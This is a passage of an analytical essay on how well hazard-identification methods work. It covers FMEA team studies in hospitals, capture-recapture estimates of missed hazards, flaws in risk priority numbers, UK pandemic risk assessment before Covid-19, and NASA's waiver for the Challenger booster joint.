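*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes the best-known hospital experiment. Shebl recruited two teams, each including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, from hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. Shebl gave both teams the same leader, facilitator and ground rules, and the same start and end points for the process.

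The teams described the process in much the same way, and each found 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Shebl reports this as a 17% overlap, dividing the 17 shared failures by all 100 entries, but that total counts each shared failure twice. The teams found 83 different failures between them, and 20% of these were on both lists. Each team found 34% of the failures the other found.

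By Shebl's count, the teams named 53 causes between them and had ten in common. They agreed even less about what to do, sharing nine of their 65 recommendations, including general ones such as training staff and encouraging doctors and nurses to talk to each other.

Some of the differences reflect who was on each team. The first team had a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews in its description of the process. This roughly fits the arithmetic of pooling experts, because people notice the hazards nearest to their own work. It suggests that combining two teams' lists is very useful. Here it would have given the trust 83 failures to consider instead of 50.

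A study in Sri Lanka found much better agreement. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists analyse how a hospital in Colombo dispensed medicines to outpatients. One team listed 48 failures and the other 42, and 69 of these 90 entries were common to both. After merging duplicates, Anjalee and colleagues report 42 distinct failures. Both teams had found 24 of these, or 57%, compared with 20% in the English study.

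Anjalee and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that FMEA is reliable, but it could also be explained by how alike the two teams were. All 13 participants were pharmacists in a department that employed 15, they had attended the same workshop on medication safety five months earlier, and the same researcher facilitated all their meetings. People who do the same job at the same counters should notice many of the same problems, but they may also miss the same ones. Neither team included a doctor, a nurse or a patient who could have pointed these out. So although the English teams' poor agreement shows that each of them missed a lot, the Sri Lankan teams could also have missed many problems despite agreeing well.

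### The incidents that the teams had not listed

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then checked the antibiotic lists against three years of the trust's incident reports. They found 52 reports that involved the two drugs, of which 22 fell within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen of the 22 (59%) were of types that the teams had identified. Of the other nine, two involved a doctor prescribing the wrong route for the drug, and seven involved patients missing a dose. Missed doses were the most common type of incident in the reports, and neither team had listed them as a failure.

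With only 22 incidents, the 59% coverage figure is very imprecise, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 77%. It also depends heavily on one omission. A single extra entry for missed doses would have raised coverage to 20 of 22, or 91%. The teams had come close to writing one. In Shebl's thesis, the first team lists "no dose" as a possible effect of unclear changes to a drug chart, and one of the second team's highest-scoring failures is giving the drug at the wrong time. The omission was therefore partly due to how the risk was recorded. A missed dose appeared only as the result of one particular mistake, so the list would not have prompted anyone to ask about the other ways a patient can miss a dose.

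The incident reports were a poor reference. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' notes. Another study found that staff spontaneously reported 1% of prescribing errors. Missed doses may look more common than they are, because they leave a gap in the drug chart and so may be easier to notice than badly chosen doses. True coverage could be higher or lower than 59%.

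The teams' ratings did not match the reports either. The teams scored most failures between five and seven out of ten for severity and expected most to recur at least monthly, but the staff who reported similar incidents had recorded little or no harm and thought them unlikely to recur. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst outcome, while the reporters had seen what happened to the patient. I think that explains the gap in severity, but under-reporting could account for much of the gap in frequency.

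Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other staff to review the lists, but only three, all consultants, replied. One immediately named important omissions, including checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. Three replies are too few to measure anything, but the exercise took little effort and still found gaps. The missed doses were already in the trust's database, and Shebl and colleagues recommend giving teams incident reports and audits to work from, as well as their own experience.

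### Estimating what both teams missed

Two lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Potts and colleagues tried this with their two workshops at the London anticoagulation service, where one group of five used SWIFT for two hours and another used the healthcare version of FMEA for six hours.

| Method | Hazards listed | Full match on the other list | Partial match | No match |
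|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61 | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| Healthcare FMEA | 72 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

The number of full matches differs between the two lists because one group sometimes split a hazard that the other kept whole. Even if partial matches are counted as full ones, less than half of each list appeared on the other. The lists also differed on the most serious hazards. Of the hazards the FMEA group wanted to pursue, it gave 12 the highest risk rating. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

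The estimate uses capture-recapture, a technique that biologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch has tags, then the first catch was probably about a quarter of the lake. For hazards, n₁ is the number on the first list, n₂ the number on the second, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the teams searched independently, the second should have found the same fraction of the first team's hazards as it found of all hazards:

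m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match, so about 23 hazards were on both lists. The formula gives 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or 191. They estimated 190 using a version that corrects for small samples. The workshops found about 110 different hazards between them, so roughly 80 would be missing from both lists.

This number is not very reliable. It is about 150 if partial matches count in full and about 270 if they don't count at all. The number of hazards in a clinic also depends partly on how finely people describe them, whereas fish are separate objects.

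The formula also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of finding each of a service's 100 easy hazards and a 5% chance of finding each of its 200 hard ones.

| | Actual number | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Hard hazards | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 25.5 |

The formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 25.5, or about 141, which is less than half the true number. The teams overlap mainly on the easy hazards, which makes the search look more complete than it was. These invented lists are about as long as the real London lists and overlap about as much.

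The London workshops were not independent either. They had the same facilitators, participants from the same jobs and, most importantly, the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only work under the service's direct control. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a central problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. Neither mentioned that a patient's paper and electronic records might disagree. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but put the question aside because it did not fit the procedure, and never added it to the final list.

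Neither team is likely to find a hazard that lies outside the diagram, so capture-recapture cannot count it. All of this would make the estimate of 190 too low. Using different methods could raise the estimate, because if SWIFT and FMEA lead people to search in different places, the lists will overlap less than independent lists would. The two lists don't show how far these errors cancel out.

Participants could not reliably judge what they had missed. Nine of the ten thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care, and nine thought the process needed more time.

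Caseley and colleagues repeated the calculation during a project in which two companies were competing for a British defence contract. Each company kept a hazard register for its proposed equipment, a system mounted on a land vehicle. Midway through the assessment, the registers had 46 and 40 entries, with 22 in common, giving an estimated total of 84 hazards. By the end they had 40 and 41 entries, with 35 in common, so the estimate fell to 47, one more than the 46 different hazards the companies had found.

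That suggests the search was nearing completion, and each company had by then found about 85% of the estimated total. Part of the improvement came from dropping some optional features, without which the midway estimate would have been 68. A different auditor also did the matching the second time. Caseley and colleagues warn that a cursory search that finds only obvious hazards will overlap almost completely with a better one. Even so, comparing the registers was cheap and found real omissions. One company had listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. The Ministry of Defence told the winning company about some of its likely omissions.

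The best use of two independent lists is probably to combine them and ask why they differ. Very little overlap is good evidence that many hazards are still missing, but almost complete overlap may mean either that the teams found nearly everything or that they just looked in the same places.

### Why multiplied scores misrank hazards

A team that finds a hazard can still rate it too low. In Shebl's experiment, the second team scored its failures far higher than the first team did. For the 17 failures both teams found, the risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 for the first team and 4,518 for the second. The teams' top-five lists had no failures in common. If the trust had acted on every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have addressed three from the first team's list and 34 from the second's. With a cut-off of 200, it would have addressed none from the first team's list.

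Different judgement is only part of the trouble, because the multiplication is itself unsound. FMEA scores are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without saying how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues illustrate the problem with two failures that have the same product:

| Failure | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Product | Product if severity rises by one |
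|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

Failure A is fairly mild but common, while B is rare but could cause a major injury. The formula gives them the same score. If the team then raises each severity rating by one point, A's score rises by 64 and B's by 24, so the milder failure moves well ahead. This difference comes only from the formula, which multiplies the extra point by 64 for A and by 24 for B, and not from anything about the patients.

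The steps of the scale can also be very uneven. On the trust's probability scale, 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days, so one point stood for a more than eightfold increase. A failure scored 6 for severity, 9 for probability and 5 for detectability has a product of 270, while one scored 7, 8 and 5 has a product of 280. The second failure therefore ranks higher, even though the first happens more than eight times as often. That ranking is right only if a severity of 7 is more than eight times as harmful as a severity of 6, which nobody on the team has said.

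The range from 1 to 1,000 suggests more precision than the scores contain. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an engineering paper by Bowles, note that multiplying the three scores can give only 120 different results. They also note that 24 combinations of scores give the same result, 120. A team that wants to compare expected harm would do better to estimate, in real units, how often a failure happens and how much harm it does each time, and multiply those. If it can't estimate them, it could at least keep the three scores separate, so that a severity of 10 stays visible.

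The ranking of failures also depends on how a team combines its members' opinions. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different scoring procedures ranked the same failures differently. They think agreeing on scores in discussion may suit FMEA better than calculating them from individual scores, because team members then hear why their colleagues disagree. This fits the evidence on Delphi panels, where reporting only the median leaves out panelists' reasons.

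Giving everyone the same list does not make them agree on priorities. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two radiotherapy centres scored the same 87 failures in a technique for irradiating the whole body, and only six failures appeared in both centres' top twenties. Two random lists of twenty would share four or five on average. The centres may have had good local reasons for their scores, but a third hospital could not have learned much from either ranking about where to begin.

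Industrial experts also disagree about how severe hazards are. The two defence companies gave the same severity grade to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. For two hazards, one company chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because one design used more toxic materials.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared seven expert teams from across Europe that had all analysed the same ammonia store. The teams that used probabilities made very different estimates of how often each accident would happen, but they ranked the accidents in largely the same order. Teams that ranked accidents deterministically, without such estimates, could reach completely different conclusions from the teams that used probabilities. Teams choose between the two approaches before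 they score anything, and the choice depends at least partly on national policy.

This is the most encouraging result on ranking, because it suggests that experts with a common method can agree on which risks matter most even when their numbers are far apart. But it comes from a well-understood type of plant, and the project left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where Suokas and Pyy had expected the methods to do worst. Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier exercise in which the teams' estimates differed by much more than the margin of error each team stated. A register that gives one team's range for a risk will therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

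### Analyses that never take place

All these studies measure what teams find once they meet, but in ordinary hospital work many teams never meet. In November 2026, *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reported a trial at a Finnish university hospital in which staff completed only 8 of the 19 proposed analyses. If the other 11 processes contained as many failures on average as the 8 that staff examined, more than half the failures across all 19 went unexamined, however well the teams worked.

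The eight teams each spent two to four hours on their analyses. Multiplied by the number of people, this comes to about 100 hours of staff time for the whole programme. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, estimated from published studies that a single FMEA takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours of staff time. Westgard (2012) quotes this figure in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. The Finnish hospital therefore completed eight analyses in roughly the staff time usually needed for one.

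It also found fewer failures in each process, about seven on average and 59 in all, which the paper describes as low compared with earlier studies. Shebl's teams found 50 each, although they examined a longer and more complicated process. Some of the Finnish topics were small, such as the use of glass bottles for pasteurising breast milk, and seven failures may be plenty for a topic of that size. No second team checked, so what the short meetings missed is unknown.

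Staff chose only one of the eight topics because of reported incidents. The others were new or recently changed processes. That makes sense for a method meant to anticipate trouble, but it leaves out old routines that people have stopped thinking about. A hospital could look at its incident reports before deciding where to spend its 100 hours. Doing so would also have helped Shebl's teams with the missed doses.

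The Finnish teams planned 52 corrective actions, but the paper does not report whether anyone carried them out. It notes that few FMEA studies follow this up. The evidence is therefore mostly about the lists that teams produce, with very little on whether patients became safer.

Dean Franklin and colleagues concluded from the wider literature that FMEA is not reliable or valid enough to rank failures numerically, and that it takes far too long for what it delivers. They still saw value in having people from different professions describe a process together. Shebl's results give this view some support, because the two teams described the use of the drugs in much the same way, even though their lists of failures, scores and recommendations differed widely. Potts and colleagues similarly suggest that discussing risk may do as much for safety as recording hazards. If they are right, a hospital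 that buys a finished register from elsewhere would lose much of the benefit.

### Accidents after hazard analysis became compulsory

The most direct evidence would be a fall in accidents after people started to analyse hazards. Two governments made hazard analysis compulsory for whole industries in 1992, so it should be possible to compare accidents before and after.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Process Safety Management standard applies to plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires them to analyse the hazards of each covered process, by HAZOP, FMEA, what-if analysis or a similar method, and to revisit the analysis at least every five years. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government required every offshore operator to submit a safety case showing that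 it had identified and controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident.

The first problem with a before-and-after comparison is the lack of earlier data. Britain began its detailed database of offshore oil and gas leaks in October 1992, on the recommendation of the same inquiry that called for safety cases, so no comparable record exists for earlier years. American chemical plants had to submit five-year accident histories to the Environmental Protection Agency, but the first were due in 1999 and went back only to 1994.

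Reported leaks on British platforms fell over the following two decades. But oil production also fell after 1999, and from 2000 the regulator ran a campaign to reduce leaks. Safety cases may have contributed to the decline, but the trend alone cannot show how much.

Both reforms also changed many other things at once. Hazard analysis is one of 14 elements in the American standard, alongside staff training, equipment maintenance, incident investigation and emergency planning. Any of these could prevent an accident that nobody had listed. In Britain, responsibility for offshore safety moved from the energy ministry to the Health and Safety Executive, and separate rules made operators fit their pipelines with emergency shut-off valves, which limit a fire even if it isn't in a register.

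The American rules almost created a natural experiment. Companies had to finish a quarter of their first analyses by May 1994 and all of them by May 1997, so for three years some processes had an analysis and others did not. But companies had to set the order by factors such as how dangerous a process was and how many workers it could harm, so the processes with an early analysis differed from the rest in ways that affect accidents. Choosing the order at random among similarly dangerous processes would have given a fair comparison.

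Disasters are also too rare for counting them to show whether registers work. If an industry has one every twenty years on average, it has a 61% chance of getting through any ten years without one, even if nothing has improved. Researchers can count smaller events such as leaks, but these are mostly familiar hazards that any list would include. A fall in leaks would therefore be little evidence that registers catch the unusual hazards that people fear are being overlooked.

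Even a well-designed comparison would test what people do with a register as well as the register itself. Potts and colleagues note that in hospitals it is hard to separate the effect of an analysis from the effect of what staff do afterwards. The two can be just as hard to separate in a process plant, where operators usually know little about the HAZOP results for their own equipment and sometimes have no access to them. If the number of accidents at such a plant stays the same, the team may have missed the hazards, or it may have found them and never told the operators.

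## What long-running risk lists foresaw and missed

It is hard to tell from accident totals whether registers catch unusual hazards, but some risk lists are old enough to compare with what happened later. Conservation scientists have checked their 2009 list of new issues that could affect wildlife. A public inquiry has examined how the British government assessed the risk of a pandemic before Covid-19. A US presidential commission investigated why NASA kept flying the space shuttle with a part that its own engineers had listed as able to destroy the vehicle.

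### Fifteen conservation issues, ten years later

A horizon scan is a search for developments that few people have noticed but that could become important. *Conservation issues on the horizon*, by Sutherland and Ockendon, explains why conservationists began a yearly one. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists kept no list of emerging risks at the time and had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon, who organise the scan, think their field could have seen the problem coming if anybody had been looking.

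The scan is a version of the Delphi method that ends in a meeting. According to the panel's papers in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*, about two dozen members ask their contacts for ideas, and each submits a few issues. The organisers circulate the combined list, which often has close to a hundred entries. Each member privately scores every issue from 1 to 1,000, giving higher scores to issues that are little known, likely to happen and large in their effects. The organisers convert the scores to ranks, keep the top few dozen issues, and ask members to investigate them. The panel then discusses these one at a time, and the person who proposed an issue cannot be among the first three to speak about it. Members privately score each issue again after discussing it, and the panel publishes the 15 with the best ranks.

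This procedure is close to what experiments on groups recommend, because people list ideas separately, discuss them, then judge alone. A single mention puts an issue on the long list, but it needs support from the middle of the panel to stay there. Sutherland and Ockendon switched from mean to median scores to reduce bias, so one enthusiast can't push a topic through by scoring it 1,000. The organisers have struggled to find members who understand the wide range of new technologies, so the panel probably overlooks some issues in that area.

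In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) returned to their first list and followed its 15 topics through the scientific literature and the news. Five topics, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment, had produced widespread effects. Six had produced moderate effects, one had produced low effects, and three had not emerged.

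Eleven of the 15 issues, or 73%, therefore had at least moderate effects. That is impressive for an exercise with a yearly budget of £9,000, although with so few issues the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%. The three that never emerged are not much of a failure, because an early-warning list on which everything came true would probably have been too cautious.

But 73% is the share of the panel's 15 chosen topics that proved important, not the share of important issues that the panel identified. None of the headline results count the important issues it missed. The 11 topics that proved important would be 55% of the total if 20 new issues came to matter in conservation over the decade, but 11% if 100 did. The review would have produced the same figures in either case, so it can't show whether the scan prevents another surprise like biofuels.

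To find out what the 2009 list missed, people who had not seen it would need to write down the new issues that mattered most by 2019, then look for each one in the list. Shebl and colleagues did much the same when they checked hospital teams' lists against later incident reports. It would also help to check what happened to the candidates that the panel voted out in 2009. If they became important as often as the 15 chosen issues did, the voting did not help identify the important ones. If several became very important, the panel had spotted those issues and then discarded them.

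The review also has smaller problems. Sutherland organised the scan and led the assessment of it, and deciding whether an effect is "moderate" takes judgement, so the ratings could be generous. Publishing a list can also lead researchers to write about its topics, making them look more important in the scientific literature. Sutherland and colleagues found that 12 conservation organisations knew more and did more about most of the issues than they had in 2009. That could be due to the scan, but the organisations would presumably have heard of microplastics without it.

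### Britain prepared for influenza

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the British government's national risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency the country faced. The full assessments are classified, but since 2008 the government has published a version called the National Risk Register.

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, examines how this list failed. The assessments had one scenario for an influenza pandemic and another for any other new infectious disease:

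| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, official figures put British deaths involving Covid-19 at over 225,000. This was more than a thousand times the government's 2019 estimate for a new disease, but little more than a quarter of its estimate for influenza. The government had therefore imagined a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19, but only one caused by influenza.

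The gap came from a planning device called the "reasonable worst case". Officials grouped similar risks and wrote one scenario for each group, meant to be challenging but plausible. To get into the 2019 assessment, a scenario needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or two, and it had to represent the consequences of its group well. Officials assumed that influenza would represent all pandemics.

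For other new diseases, the health department used data from the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in Britain. The government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had called a similar outbreak probable, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. A larger outbreak then got no scenario. Hallett calls the use of SARS alone a significant error, because it led planners to expect that no disease other than influenza would spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

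The two scenarios also led to different plans, and neither suited Covid-19. The influenza scenario assumed that nobody would manage to slow the disease, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would stop an outbreak among only a couple of thousand people. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling infections, planned for a few hundred cases. So nobody prepared to trace the contacts of millions of people or assessed in advance how a lockdown would affect schools, businesses or other medical care.

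Mostly, then, Britain had listed the risk in the wrong form, but naming the right disease would not have been enough. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, said it was a fundamental failure of doctrine to assume that large numbers of people would inevitably fall ill. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed, adding that it was also sensible to plan for what to do when all else fails. Britain would presumably also have lacked plans for stopping an influenza pandemic as bad as the one in the assessment.

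The government also overlooked the risk by rating the entry for a new disease far too low and by failing to act on some of what it had listed. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but the government did not produce it when Hallett asked. In Northern Ireland, the health department's 2018/2019 register warned that poor planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. Officials told the Inquiry that they had lacked the resources to do more about it.

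Britain had several registers, but they were not written independently. If they had been, one might have included risks that another missed. Officials in Scotland took the British assessment and replaced the population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh government relied on the British assessment, and its own 2019 corporate register had only a general entry for a "disruption event", which could equally have meant a pandemic, a flood or a power cut. Northern Ireland also followed the British approach.

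### Could anyone have known?

Hallett rejects the claim, made to the Inquiry by several witnesses and departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already caused outbreaks in several countries, and one of the Inquiry's expert witnesses described a coronavirus pandemic as a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Hallett is not relying only on hindsight, because British scientists had identified coronaviruses as a danger before Covid-19. But she accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected the country to be fully prepared for a pandemic of this size.

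The best defence of the single scenario is limited capacity. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, said the unit could not realistically write several pandemic scenarios. She argued that the system needed to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly when something happened. This is reasonable if the chosen scenario calls for all the capabilities that might matter, but the influenza scenario did not, because it gave nobody a reason to build large-scale testing and contact tracing.

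Many witnesses, including Whitty and the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two witnesses explicitly rejected the idea, one of them the head of the agency that now handles health security. Hallett concludes that groupthink was at least part of the cause. Officials, experts and ministers wrongly believed that Britain was well prepared, that preparing for influenza was enough, and that they did not need to study measures such as lockdowns in advance. International praise probably made the first belief harder to question. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked Britain second in the world overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic.

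Hallett acknowledges that "groupthink" describes what happened better than it explains it. She writes that either nobody had thought about these problems or nobody could get enough other people to act on them. Adding new members to a panel may help in the first case, but it won't help much if people had thought of the problems and were ignored.

Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told Cameron in October 2013 that officials were using the risk assessment fairly well to plan how to handle emergencies, but unevenly to prevent them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014 but could not get others to fix the problem, and he told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record.

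For a new virus on a pandemic scale, the division of labour may have mattered more, because each group could do its own job properly and still leave the overall risk for another to assess. One advisory committee dealt with respiratory viruses but did not advise on hypothetical future ones. Another considered only diseases that pass from animals to people. The committee on dangerous pathogens did not scan the horizon for new threats, and a panel that had assessed all emerging infections except pandemic influenza existed only before 2012.

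### What the government changed

Hallett wants governments to assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case. They would consider how to prevent the risk, how it might combine with others, and how it would affect vulnerable people, and would compare it with the country's actual capacity to respond. She also recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, and regular use of red teams, which are groups of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan.

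In January 2025, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on one scenario in isolation and promised to give other scenarios more prominence, but it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government had been slow to act in early 2020 because it concentrated on whether the worst case would happen and gave too little attention to what was likely. Adding scenarios to the list would help with this only if ministers used them during the emergency.

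The UK government (2025) reported that by July 2025 five groups of outside technical and scientific experts were reviewing risks each time officials updated the assessment, with three more groups to follow. It had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial method that compares the impact of many scenarios with the country's ability to respond, instead of ranking risks by likelihood.

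The pandemic entry changed more slowly. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an entry from an edition before 2026, still bases its worst case on "an influenza-like illness", with up to 840,000 deaths, and lists a novel coronavirus as one of several variations. However, the entry commits the government to preparing for diseases that spread by any of five routes: through the air, by touch, through food and water, through blood or sex, and by carriers such as mosquitoes. It also calls for contact tracing that the government can expand quickly, which the old plans lacked.

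The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. Its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), describes the pandemic risk as "disease X", a disease caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. The guide puts the chance of such a pandemic at 5% to 25% over five years and rates its impact as catastrophic, the highest category. It still assumes that up to half the population will fall ill, but states that the share could be higher or lower.

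This likelihood is about the same as before Covid-19. Officials had told Hancock that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, which is about 14% over five years (1 − 0.97⁵), in the middle of the new range. The government has instead corrected its description of the risk.

The 2026 edition has 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios. Several of the changes follow recent events. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and revised the entry on a national power cut after the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025. These are sensible updates, but they don't show that the process can find a hazard before it causes a disaster. Officials also raised the loss of drinking water, a risk already on the list, to the highest impact category after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. This is better evidence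 of foresight because they corrected the rating before a disaster exposed the mistake.

The reform that Hallett put first is still unfinished. The Cabinet Office acknowledges in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the earlier pandemic scenario relied on influenza. It is reviewing how to include several scenarios for each risk and will start applying the lessons in 2027. A separate assessment by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) already includes a scenario for a novel coronavirus pandemic.

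The Cabinet Office has also used a red team for the first time, to test how well the country could respond to its worst-case scenarios across 23 capabilities, such as dealing with floods. This is useful, but a team that tests plans against existing scenarios may not notice that one is missing. The expert panels are mainly responsible for noticing that. Recording which scenarios they add and which ratings they change would be a good way to test them.

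A better list does not guarantee better preparation, either. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (November 2026) found the country seriously underprepared for the risks it faces. Its recommendations mostly concern who is in charge, who pays and what businesses must do, and rewriting scenarios would not settle those questions.

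### Challenger and the waiver

NASA had correctly described the hazard that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and had put it in the most serious category. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, traced the history of that joint in its June 1986 report.

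NASA compiled its critical items list using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A part was rated Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and Criticality 1R (for "redundant") if this would happen only when a backup failed too. In 1980 NASA listed the booster joints as 1R because two rubber rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint.

However, tests had shown that the pressure of ignition bent the joint slightly open, which could leave the second ring too loose to seal it. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. The new entry listed the possible result as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew.

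The shuttle programme's rules required a backup for parts like the booster joint. A part without one could fly only with a waiver, a formal exemption that managers approved based on written reasons for keeping the design. The reasons for the joint were mostly past successes. Engineers had found no leaks in 180 joints from ground tests and the first five flights, and the Titan rocket had used 1,076 similar joints successfully. NASA headquarters approved the waiver in March 1983. By then, hot gas had eroded a sealing ring in one of the joints on the shuttle's second flight.

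Managers had to write on the list that the joint could kill the crew, but once they had done so and signed the waiver, they had permission to keep flying it. The change also did not reach all of NASA's records, and five weeks after the accident a problem-tracking system at Marshall still listed the joint as 1R.

Damage to the rings became more common. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that gas had burned through the first ring of a joint in a booster's nozzle and damaged the second. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred launches until engineers solved the problem or managers formally waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, set up a team to redesign the joint, but the shuttle kept flying. The senior NASA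 managers who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Every safe landing made the next waiver look more reasonable, although 24 safe flights are weak evidence about a rare disaster. Even if each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of being fatal, NASA would have had a 29% chance of completing the first 24 without an accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The critical items list could not settle this disagreement because it ranked parts only by the consequences of failure. Hundreds of parts shared the top category, and the list did not show which of them were most likely to fail.

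The night before the launch was unusually cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol feared that the rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The temperature at the pad was 36°F (2°C) at launch. Open disagreement improves decisions in some experiments on dissent, but here the engineers who disagreed had no power to stop the launch.

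Challenger was therefore mainly a failure to act on a listed risk, although managers also rated its likelihood too low. An effective remedy existed. After the accident, NASA added a third ring, heaters, and a metal lip to stop the joint from opening, and no booster joint failed in the shuttle's 110 later missions.

### Finding the disasters that did not happen

On the night before the launch, the engineers and managers made a statistical mistake that also affects the study of risk registers. They compared the temperatures only of flights on which the rings had been damaged, and saw no clear pattern because some of those flights had been warm and some cold. The pattern appeared when the Commission added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above had damaged rings, but all four colder flights did.

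Anyone who judges registers by studying disasters leaves out the successes. Suppose an organisation lists 100 hazards that would each cause a disaster if ignored, and it deals successfully with 90 of them. The other ten become disasters. Investigators find all ten in the register and conclude that listing hazards achieves nothing, although it may have helped prevent the other 90. The conservation review has the opposite bias, because it began with the issues on the list and so could not find the ones that were missing.

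A fairer method would be to pick entries at random from an old register and find out what happened to each. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether listing a risk made a difference. Defence Online (2026) reports that the British government removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies from its register because the country had become less dependent on them. Listing the risk may have helped reduce that dependence, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the government an overwhelming reason to buy gas elsewhere anyway.

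The influenza entry did prompt some useful work. In 2016, the government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Officials in the exercise asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to authorise emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. Hunt refused, and officials wrote new procedures for making such decisions. Hallett calls Hunt's refusal an excellent example of a minister challenging advice. The episode shows that an entry can lead people to find and fix a flaw in a plan, though not that the new procedures saved lives.

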